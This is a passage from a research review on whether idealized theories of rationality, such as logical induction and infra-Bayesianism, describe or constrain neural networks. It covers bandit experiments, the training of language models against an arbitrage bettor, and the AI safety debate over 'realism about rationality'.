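This confirms that the program works, but it is weak evidence for infra-Bayesianism. The agent knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn and no Knightian uncertainty to handle. Any program that compares whole policies by their expected payoff, and lets the prediction depend on the policy, would make the same choice.

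### What worst-case planning costs

Another experiment does involve Knightian uncertainty. One slot machine pays 1 with probability 0.7 and another with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, the better-paying machine also has a small chance of costing 1,000 on each pull. The infra-Bayesian agent has ordinary probabilities for which machine pays more often, but none for whether the world is risky. The table compares this agent with a Bayesian one that always picks the machine it expects to be better.

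| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Median regret | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

The infra-Bayesian agent avoided the disaster that the Bayesian agent with a badly wrong prior suffered, but it had no advantage over a Bayesian agent with the right prior. In mostly safe worlds, its regret was about 100 times the Bayesian's.

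The Bayesian failed because the experiment gave it a very wrong prior. Almost any other prior would have protected it in these worlds. The regrets imply that each run lasted 100 pulls and that the trap had a 1% chance of going off on each pull, for an average loss of 10 per pull. A Bayesian that knows which machine pays more often therefore expects 0.7 − 10*q* per pull from that machine and 0.3 from the other, where *q* is its probability that the world is risky. It avoids the trap whenever *q* is above 4%.

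The regret in safe worlds comes from playing the worse machine in about 99 of 100 pulls. The agent cannot discover its mistake, because the worse machine behaves identically in safe and risky worlds. More hypotheses could help, or a class of worlds that allows safe exploration.

The program handles only a few possible outcomes, small sets of hypotheses, and problems without states that change in response to the agent's actions. Its regret still grows in proportion to the number of rounds. The √*T* regret guarantees for infra-Bayesian learners apply to other algorithms, so this agent shows that the decision rule and the update can run on a computer, but not that they can support efficient learning.

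### The search for a working logical inductor

*Logical induction in Python*, a free package on PyPI, implements Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm. Its developer designed it to be simple rather than fast. The original algorithm lists every efficient trader, but in this version the user supplies one trader with each new observation. The program then searches for prices at which the traders can't profit.

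In an example that comes with the package, the first update sets the price of "the sky is blue" to 1 and the price of "the sky is blue or the sky is green" to 0, although the first claim implies the second. The next update swaps the prices. The criterion permits such errors as long as they don't continue forever. To get a true logical inductor, the user would have to keep supplying traders until every efficient one had been included. The time needed to find prices also grows exponentially with the number of sentences.

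Nobody appears to have built an approximation of a logical inductor that can assign probabilities to a useful range of claims. In a master's thesis, Pozorski (2021) added a prediction market to the training of neural networks and described the resulting models as logical inductors. The models did well on simple tasks with two possible labels. These results don't establish that the models are logical inductors, because the definition concerns every efficient trader and an unlimited number of days.

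*Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2025) proposes agents made of many small programs that bid for the right to act. The winner pays the previous owner, collects any reward from its action, and then sells the right to the next bidder. In a more ambitious version, the programs trade separate parts of the world's state, but finding the right prices for such a market is often intractable. The paper reports no experiments.

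A market of this kind can provably reproduce the output of a simple neural network. But the proof gives all the money to programs that each carry out one layer of the network, so none of the network's behavior results from competition between them. The proof therefore doesn't show that networks are already markets or that they inherit any of the rationality of markets.

Oesterheld and colleagues' decision-making agents would be easier to build, though slow to learn. If the *i*-th hypothesis receives its first allowance only after round *i*, only finitely many hypotheses can bid in any round's auction, and the agent can ignore the rest.

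### Training a language model against a bettor

Dragonevskiy trained language models against a bettor who can compare only two claims at a time, rather than trying to cover every trader. This method changes the model's weights, whereas Paleka and colleagues' program repaired a forecaster's answers afterward.

Before any training, Dragonevskiy measured four models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, having decided in advance to stop the project if the median arbitrage profit was below 0.05 for all of them. The highest median was 0.024, which met the criterion for stopping, but there were large profits on some topics that the medians did not reflect. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model was almost perfectly coherent about capital cities, but its median profit was 0.43 on the heights of mountains and 0.48 on the lengths of rivers. The maximum is 0.5, which a model reaches if it assigns probability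 1 to both a claim and its negation. Probabilities also differed between Russian and English versions of the same question. Dragonevskiy wrote down new criteria and continued the project.

The first training experiment used the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Four control runs trained it only to answer factual questions. Four other runs added a penalty equal to the largest profit a bettor could guarantee by betting on either a claim and its negation or the same claim in two formats. The median profit on negations was 0.331 in the control runs and 0.003 in the runs with the penalty.

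Two of the four penalized runs had achieved this by becoming useless, answering questions about chains of comparisons no better than chance. Dragonevskiy found two forms of collapse, neither of which a bettor who only compares claims can profit from. A model can give every claim a probability of 50%, or give extreme probabilities that agree with each other but are unrelated to the truth.

The next experiment added a calibration term, the squared difference between the model's probability and the truth value for claims whose truth is known. A later experiment kept this term and removed the bettor to separate their effects.

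| | Before training | Facts only | Facts and calibration | Facts, calibration and bettor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median profit on negations | 0.237 | 0.282 | 0.118 | 0.0015 |
| Mean profit between formats | 0.097 | 0.116 | 0.137 | 0.041 |

The calibration term accounts for part of the improvement on negations, but only the bettor made answers agree between formats. The model trained with both answered 84.8% of new factual questions correctly, compared with 83.2% when trained on facts alone. Eight of the ten runs avoided collapse, the number Dragonevskiy had required.

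A method that takes less compute is to leave the weights unchanged and move the model's probabilities to the nearest coherent ones. This raised accuracy by 8.5 percentage points on claims paired with their negations, but lowered it by about 3 points on claims paired with paraphrases. Accuracy can fall because making two answers agree can move the better one toward the worse one.

Dragonevskiy also replaced the exact bettor with a small network that had to find profitable bets itself. It could choose among four real opportunities and four decoys, without being told which were which, and learned to put 75% of its stake on the real ones. The language model trained against this network became about as coherent as the one trained against the exact bettor. This matters for ordinary text because nobody has a list of which claims contradict each other.

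The method partly carried over to other models. Phi-3.5, from another developer, became more coherent and more accurate. It also stayed far more coherent than its control group on a phrasing of negation that was absent from training. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the profit on negations fell to zero, but one of four runs collapsed and another narrowly missed the stability criterion. Four further runs with a weaker bettor or a stronger calibration term were all stable, but four are too few to establish that these changes reliably prevent instability.

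A final check showed that, before any of this training, the same 7-billion-parameter model gave one side a probability of roughly 95% or more in about nine cases out of ten. Such confidence makes coherence easy, because a model that gives 100% to one claim and 0% to its negation passes the test whether or not it is right. Some of the apparent gain in coherence with size in the original measurements is therefore only a gain in confidence. The pattern may be specific to Qwen, since SmolLM3, a model from another family, was much more confident about real facts than about fictional ones, as it should be.

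The tests used claims built from templates, most of them similar to those in training, and Dragonevskiy has not tried the method on free text.

### Norms that training imposes and norms it produces

Developers can impose a bounded norm on a network if they can express a violation as a number and penalize it. This training can also reduce violations that the penalty doesn't cover. After training against a bettor limited to two claims, the profit from violations of transitivity, a rule that connects three claims, fell from 0.0036 to 0.0015. Dragonevskiy's theory had predicted no improvement on such rules.

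The control group is better evidence about networks in general, since nobody penalized its incoherence. Training on facts alone raised its accuracy from 55% to 83%, but the profit from violations of transitivity also rose, from 0.0036 to 0.020, so greater accuracy did not make it more coherent. Base models, by contrast, are calibrated without anyone training them to be, and researchers have some reason to expect calibration in untested base models.

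An imposed norm does not support such a prediction about networks trained without it. Even for a network trained with it, success on the penalized measure does not show that the training worked. The bettor made almost no profit in both the runs that collapsed and the runs that worked, and distinguishing them required questions with known answers.

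## Whether these theories constrain networks or idealize in another way

Researchers in AI safety have long disagreed about whether they can learn anything from a theory of rationality about networks that nobody trained to follow it. Richard Ngo gave the dispute a name in September 2018 with the phrase "realism about rationality". *Something like realism about rationality*, a wiki page on the debate, notes that the participants also disagree about what the dispute is.

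### Momentum and fitness

Ngo compared momentum with evolutionary fitness. Physicists can define momentum with an exact equation and prove things about it. Biologists need the concept of fitness, but nobody can write a simple equation for a particular animal's fitness, because it depends on the animal's whole body, genes and surroundings. A realist about rationality, in Ngo's sense, thinks intelligent reasoning is more like momentum. Such a realist finds it natural that there is one ideal decision theory, and that contradictory beliefs are very bad even when they do no visible harm. Ngo was skeptical of this view, partly because intelligence in people, animals and neural networks is messy. He was also skeptical of *agent foundations*, the mathematical study of what agents are and how they should reason. Much of this research took place at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI),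 where logical induction was developed.

Abram Demski, who worked on agent foundations at MIRI, replied that rationality is probably closer to fitness, and that this is no reason to ignore it. Biologists learn from models of evolution that assume perfectly separate generations and perfectly random mating, which no population has. But Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, concluded from the comparison that someone who wants to know how antidepressants work will learn more by watching an animal that takes one than by studying fitness.

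Vanessa Kosoy argued that a general theory can be simpler than the things it covers. A theory of planets is simpler than a full description of Earth, so the messiness of brains doesn't show that intelligence has no simple theory. This seems right, but a theory of planets doesn't specify where Earth's mountains are, and people may most want to know that kind of detail about a particular network.

Another participant objected that algorithms tend to get more complicated as they get better. The schoolbook method for multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices takes about *n*³ steps, while far more complicated methods take about *n*^2.4. Kosoy answered that the simple method is enough if one only wants an algorithm that runs in polynomial time. Both points are correct, but for *n* = 1,000 the two step counts differ by a factor of about 63, not counting the constants that such formulas omit. A theory that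 ignores factors of this size can't rule out much about a network with a fixed amount of compute.

Demski concluded that any theory of bounded rationality finer than logical induction has to depend on the hardware. Daniel Filan, who hosts the podcast AXRP, expected a theory about as neat as electromagnetism, with the available computation as one of its inputs. Electromagnetism likewise requires measurements of each material's properties. Bounded optimality takes the machine as an input, but its definition gives no practical way to calculate the best program for a machine of any size.

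In 2020 Ngo restated his worry by comparing rationality to fitness. One animal can be fitter than another even though there is no such thing as a perfectly fit animal, and "perfectly rational" may be just as meaningless. He doubted that the limit of arbitrarily high intelligence would tell us much about the AI systems people are worried about. Demski replied that logical induction moves away from that limit, because it concerns how a reasoner with limited computation improves. This only partly answers Ngo, since logical inductors compute a finite amount each day but their guarantees still concern infinitely many days. Ngo now holds something close to the view he criticized, and thinks researchers should treat even sociology and ethics much more like physics.

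### Building on a theory

Shah suggested testing whether engineers can build on the theory. A programmer can add two numbers in Python without thinking about circuits, because the layers underneath almost never fail. Shah thought an imprecise theory could help with what it directly describes, but not with something two or more steps away. He saw at least two steps here, from the theory to machine learning and from machine learning to advanced AI.

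Filan pointed out that individual transistors also fail, and computers still work because their designers allow for those failures. A theory with known margins of error can therefore support further layers. Shah agreed in principle but doubted that theories of embedded agents would ever have margins narrow enough to be useful.

So far, the margin in the calibration theorem is narrow enough to use, but the regret bound for infra-Bayesian agents that act in episodes is much too wide, and logical induction has no general margin.

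Demski also appealed to computer security, where engineers become confident in a system through an argument that rests on a few assumptions, each very likely, rather than by predicting exactly what attackers will do. Shah replied that the assumptions would have to be about the system people actually build. This is a serious problem for the existing theorems. Some of their assumptions are unverified for large language models, such as the assumption that training gets within a known distance of the best network. The rest are nearly equivalent to the conclusion, as with calibration.

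### Guarantees, concepts and predictions

Defenders of these theories want different things from them. Kosoy does not expect a theory to predict exactly what an AI will do, because predicting a powerful optimizer's output that closely would take either a comparably powerful algorithm or far more computation. One critic replied that a person can work out what a program for Fibonacci numbers will do without running it. Kosoy agreed that some properties are predictable, and hopes that provable safety will be one of them.

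The model for this is cryptography. Cryptographers use complexity theory to work out what kind of security they can get and under which assumptions, and engineers must then make sure that a real system meets those assumptions. On this view the theory is for agents that nobody has built yet, so the incoherence of current language models is no evidence against it. Such theories are *prescriptive* in the sense used by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which distinguishes the term from both normative and descriptive. A prescriptive theory recommends what to do given both a standard and the abilities of whoever has to meet it. By that measure Kosoy's program is at an early stage, because the infra-Bayesian learner that is known to be both fast and reliable handles only a narrow class of bandit problems.

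Demski is more interested in understanding. In one of his puzzles, a troll blows up a bridge if an agent crosses it for a bad reason. An ordinary learning agent might cope well, because it eventually discards any hypothesis that makes it do badly. But Demski wants to know what the correct reasoning is, and watching the agent succeed doesn't reveal it. Another researcher in the field denied that any true rationality or true decision theory exists in the world, and gave the simpler motive that AI safety seems fairly hopeless as long as people are this confused about what agency and intelligence are.

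A theory that aims only for clarity can succeed without constraining any network, but then it is hard to tell whether it has succeeded. Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, compared the field to the early theory of computation, which people worked out with little help from experiments once they had the idea of a computing machine. Altair found it hard even to think of a relevant experiment, since the powerful agents in question don't exist yet.

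An anonymous commenter objected that researchers can already test their ideas on people and AI models. If a theory of agency explains nothing about either, the commenter saw no reason to trust it about the first really powerful systems. Those systems may be messy too, and the commenter quoted Nate Soares of MIRI, who expects the first artificial minds to be a pile of badly organized parts with no clearly separate goal. The commenter also suspected that computation is unusual in having such a neat theory, since people have failed to formalize many other ideas that seemed just as clear.

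A second commenter, aysja, defended thinking from first principles with examples including Turing machines, Einstein's thought experiments, and Erwin Schrödinger's prediction that the hereditary material would be an aperiodic crystal, a solid with an orderly but non-repeating structure. The first commenter answered that such ideas succeeded because scientists then checked them. This is true of Schrödinger's prediction, which could have failed, but less true of Turing machines, because the theorem that no program can decide in every case whether another program will halt was proved without experiment. That theorem applies to every network. Impossibility results constrain networks, but usually only in the hardest cases.

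A third critic compared agent foundations to string theory, which physicists also can't test because its subject matter is so extreme. Altair replied that the goal is a theory that makes testable predictions about current and near-future systems, and the critic asked for examples. The best candidates are the predictions about small transformers, such as when a network will switch from generalizing to memorizing. These predictions come from Bayes' rule combined with facts about how transformers learn, and don't depend on logical induction or infra-Bayesianism.

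### Does selection remove exploitable errors?

The main argument for expecting networks to follow these norms without being instructed to is that they are selected for performance. Training strengthens whatever lowers the loss or raises the reward, and developers release the models that perform best. Errors that hurt performance should therefore tend to disappear, so more capable systems should have fewer of them and look more like rational agents. The good calibration of most base models fits this argument.

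The argument only works for errors that hurt performance in practice. In a discussion of logical induction, Kosoy asked Demski why it should matter that traders could exploit an agent if no one in its environment can make those trades. Demski accepted this as a weakness, but replied that Dutch book arguments keep leading to properties that look right for other reasons. He said he would welcome a formal link to practical success, and no one has supplied a general one. Networks are trained to reduce a loss function rather than to withstand traders, and the two-author theorem describes a case in which incoherence lowers the loss.

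The best network of a given size may still make errors that raise its loss. Suppose a network contradicts itself on a type of question that accounts for one token in ten million, and each contradiction adds half a bit of loss. Correcting the error would lower the average loss by 0.00000005 bits. If using the same weights for a more common kind of text would lower the average loss by more than that, the best network of that size will still make the error. So a network could be both bounded-optimal and incoherent. Anyone who uses the selection argument has to say which norm selection is supposed to favor.

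Selection can also stop a system from being exploited without improving its reasoning. When Dragonevskiy penalized a language model for its losses to a bettor, the model became almost perfectly coherent but useless in some runs.

If networks regularly traded, negotiated or set prices, people would look for their inconsistencies and profit from them, and developers would have a reason to fix the ones that cost money. Coherence should then improve first on questions where people can profit from inconsistency, which is a testable prediction. Networks would still be far from meeting the logical induction criterion, which covers patterns that no actual opponent will ever find.

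### The same norm with different goals

Suppose two perfectly calibrated agents both give a drug a 90% chance of curing a patient. One administers the drug because it wants the patient to live, and the other withholds it because it wants the patient to die. Both maximize expected utility, and no norm for beliefs distinguishes them. The world-model theorems don't distinguish them either, because those theorems apply to any agent that succeeds at the goals it is given, regardless of what it would do if it were given none.

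Perhaps the theories' most important limit for safety is that they don't predict which goals a network will have. Logical induction and the calibration theorems don't mention goals, and the other theories take a utility or reward function as given. Mallen and Shlegeris point out that networks with quite different motives can earn the same reward in training, so even knowing the reward function wouldn't be enough to identify a network's goals.

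But coherence could make an agent's goals easier to discover, because an observer can infer more from its choices when its beliefs don't change with the wording of a question. Suppose an agent can have a certain outcome that it values at 0.5, and gives it up only for gambles it considers better. It turns down a plan that it thinks has a 90% chance of success and that is worth nothing if it fails. It must then value success at no more than about 0.56, since 0.9 × 0.56 ≈ 0.5. If its probability for the same plan ranges from 50% to 90% depending on the wording, the refusal shows only that it values success at no more than 1.

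### A descriptive version of logical induction

Most work on logical induction treats it as a norm. In 2026, a researcher mentored by Ngo made a two-part proposal on the forum LessWrong to develop logical induction into a descriptive theory of embedded agents.

One part of the proposal defines actions and goals in terms of a logical inductor's beliefs. A logical inductor has accurate beliefs about its own beliefs. If some of those beliefs control a motor, the inductor will learn that they come true whenever it holds them. The proposal defines actions as beliefs of this kind, and goals as statements that the inductor considers likely and that depend on its actions. For example, if a robot's expectation that it will turn left makes it turn left, turning left is an action. If the robot also expects to reach its charger because it turns left, reaching the charger is a goal.

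As it stands, the definition is too broad. The robot also expects to wear down its wheels, and this depends on its actions, but wearing them down isn't one of its goals. The author acknowledges a similar problem with the definition of actions and hopes to solve it by describing the boundary between agent and environment more carefully.

The other part concerns preferences. The logical induction algorithm runs through a list of traders, and those near the top have the most influence on prices. The order of the list is arbitrary, so two inductors can meet the same criterion and still behave differently for a long time. The author suggests that the order gives an inductor something like a character. On this view, an agent that keeps taking $5 when it could have $10 would be acting on a preference for the $5, not making a mistake.

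This comes close to making the theory fit anything, like the utility function that assigns 1 to whatever a network did. The author replies that if the choice conflicts with the inductor's actual preferences, there will be prediction errors, and a wealthy trader will push toward the ten. But in the five-and-ten problem, bets on the ten are void as long as the agent takes the five, so traders who are right about the ten earn nothing from those bets.

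The author acknowledges that the main obstacle is the criterion's extreme strength, giving the example that an inductor must keep up with the digits of π. The author also knows of no good way to approximate an algorithm that essentially tries everything.

One suggested remedy is to protect the inductor only against simple traders, meaning those that a short program can describe. This would not fix the author's own example, because a program that computes digits of π and bets on them is very short. The restricted class would also need a tighter limit on running time than the original criterion has.

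A finite list of traders would change more. If the list were short, the bound on what each trader can win would be small. The algorithm would no longer be guaranteed to detect every efficiently computable pattern, but the theory would have implications for finite stretches of time. Dragonevskiy's bettors, who compare at most two or three claims, are an example of such a restriction.

### Simplifications that relax and ones that don't

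Every scientific theory simplifies, so it is not a decisive objection that no network is an ideal agent. It matters more whether a theory's conclusions hold under slightly more realistic assumptions.

Norton (2012), in *Approximation and Idealization*, distinguishes an approximation, which is an inexact description of a real system, from an idealization, which is a different system that resembles the real one in some respects. Limits can supply one without the other, as he shows with three shapes:

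- Stretch a ball into a longer and longer capsule of radius 1. Its ratio of surface area to volume approaches 2, which is also the ratio for an infinite cylinder. The cylinder is a good idealization of a long capsule.
- Let the ball grow in every direction. The ratio approaches zero, but there is no infinitely large ball for it to belong to, because every point of a ball is a finite distance from the center.
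- Stretch the ball into an ellipsoid. The ratio approaches 3π/4, or about 2.36, but the ellipsoid itself turns into the infinite cylinder, whose ratio is 2. The cylinder is a misleading guide to long ellipsoids.

Infra-Bayesianism relaxes the assumption of a single probability distribution, and its agent approaches the ordinary Bayesian in the same way that the capsule approaches the cylinder. If the credal set for the urn of unknown proportions narrows from 40–60% red to 49–51%, the agent's value for a $100 bet on red rises from $40 to $49. If the set narrows to exactly 50%, the agent is an ordinary Bayesian and values the bet at $50. Resource-rational models likewise approach the ideal agent as the penalty for deviating from the default policy falls toward zero.

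A complete model of the world inside an embedded agent is more like the infinitely large ball. A bigger agent can model more of its surroundings, but it also has more of itself to model, and a series of ever bigger agents does not lead to one with a complete model.

Logical induction resembles the ellipsoid. Consider a reasoner that prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents until day *k* and follows the logical induction algorithm from then on. For every *k*, it is a logical inductor, because only finitely many of its prices differ from the algorithm's. As *k* grows without limit, these reasoners approach one that prices the claim at 50 cents forever, which is not a logical inductor. Because reasoners that meet the criterion can behave more and more like one that violates it, anyone who wants to say how close a network is to being a logical inductor needs a separate measure, such as arbitrage profit.

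Some philosophers deny that scientists have to remove their idealizations. Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, argue that these critics take removal to mean returning to a complete description of the world, which is an unrealistic demand. In practice, physicists check a model against a slightly more realistic one. Niels Bohr's model of the hydrogen atom ignored relativity. Arnold Sommerfeld added relativity, which refined the energy levels and predicted a fine structure in the spectrum, although his model still treated the proton as having no internal structure.

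In the successful experiments on small transformers, researchers started with an ideal learner, removed one idealization, left others in place and obtained a new prediction. Wurgaft and colleagues started with a learner that makes perfect use of its data, then slowed its learning to match that of networks. Piotrowski and colleagues started with the full Bayesian update and kept only what attention can compute in parallel.

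Rice (2018) argues in *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* that many idealized models distort their subject as a whole, so nobody can isolate the distortions and show that each is harmless. Logical induction in its full generality seems to be such a model. Its theorems cover every efficiently computable pattern because no efficient trader can exploit the reasoner, so removing traders from the model also removes theorems.

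| Theory | Form of guarantee | Main premise | Prediction at a finite amount of computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical induction | In the limit, against every efficient trader with limited risk | No such trader can make unlimited profit | None from the criterion; very loose bounds for one algorithm |
| Infra-Bayesianism | Low regret against the worst case that a true hypothesis allows | Some hypothesis is true, and the class is learnable | Regret bounds for particular algorithms, often very large |
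| Bounded optimality | No program does better on the same machine | The search for a program gets close to the best one | Definite, but calculable only for small problems |
| Resource-rational analysis | The best balance of decision quality and cost within a class of strategies | The researcher knows the strategies and their costs | How effort and strategy should change when costs change |

### Why an ideal matters to an agent that can't reach it

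These comparisons treat the ideal agent as a description that might be roughly true. Treating it as a norm requires a different justification. Colyvan (2013), in *Idealisations in normative models*, argues that many so-called norms of rationality are only simplifications that make theorists' work easier, like treating a fluid as incompressible. If so, a network that violates one isn't necessarily reasoning badly. The network that leaves a rare contradiction uncorrected is an example. Weirich (2018), in *Change in the Decision Sciences*, describes how normative models of choice become more general as theorists remove their idealizations. Accounting for the computation that a choice requires removes one such idealization.

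Getting closer to the Bayesian ideal isn't always better for a limited agent, though a common defense of the ideal is that agents can at least approach it. Suppose one explanation has a probability of 70% and its only rival has 30%. An ideal agent that has to guess always picks the first and is right 70% of the time. An agent that picks each explanation as often as it is likely to be true is right only 58% of the time, but Davis cites work showing that this second strategy can be more rational under certain limits on memory.

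It can also be unclear what the ideal is. Comparing an agent with its ideal counterpart requires giving both the same information, and Daoust points out in *The Comparison Problem for Approximating Epistemic Ideals* that this is sometimes impossible. For instance, a network might know from its test results that it gets 20% of long multiplications wrong. A logically omniscient agent gets none wrong, so it can't have that information about itself, and its confidence in its own arithmetic doesn't show how confident the network should be.

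*The End of Decision Theory* argues that decision theory describes how an idealized decider decides, in order to help explain real behavior. It also argues that real agents shouldn't try to be more like ideal ones, because much of what ideal agents do makes sense only for them. This view fits the evidence on networks better than either extreme, but it makes the theory's value depend on whether its explanations work. *Robustness and the Distinctive Properties of Epistemic Ideals* (2026) adds that results about ideal agents have to be confirmed in less ideal settings before anyone relies on them. Nobody has done this for most of the theorems about logical inductors.

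### Does alignment need new theory?

Demski thought people might be able to build very capable AI without much understanding, by applying enough computing power and enough tricks, but that aligning such systems with high confidence would require a better theory. He was pessimistic that the theory would arrive in time, but considered the alternatives hopeless enough to work on it anyway. Developers have since built very capable networks without a theory of this kind, but that doesn't confirm that aligning them with high confidence requires one.

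Shah inferred that researchers should study machine learning systems directly. Concepts drawn from those systems can be useful even if they are imprecise, because they already describe the systems that have to be safe. He granted that theory would be more useful if AI capabilities jumped suddenly and people had to get everything right beforehand, with little chance to experiment, but even then he wasn't convinced that MIRI's approach was right. Altair's anonymous critic went further and asked why anyone concerned with AI safety should fund work that gives no way to tell when its results apply.

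Researchers who want to predict a current model's behavior have learned more from measurements, and from norms corrected by those measurements, than from theorems about agents in the limit. This evidence from networks supports Shah on one point, but it is much weaker evidence against Kosoy's program, which would replace or redesign the learning algorithm. That program's success depends on whether someone can find algorithms that have useful guarantees and also compete with ordinary training.

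The choice of theory could also affect what an aligned system should aim for. Demski points out that people's preferences change when they think, even without new evidence, as when someone sleeps on a decision and wakes up surer of it. He wants systems that learn human values to allow for this, and logical induction does, because its prices can change through reasoning alone. Kosoy finds it fairly easy to imagine that a person has a fixed utility function, apart from an inconsistent way of discounting the future, and suspects that philosophical deliberation about values may be partly for show. A system built on Kosoy's assumption would try to discover what a person already wants, while one built on Demski's would also have to work out how those wants would change on reflection and which changes the person would endorse.
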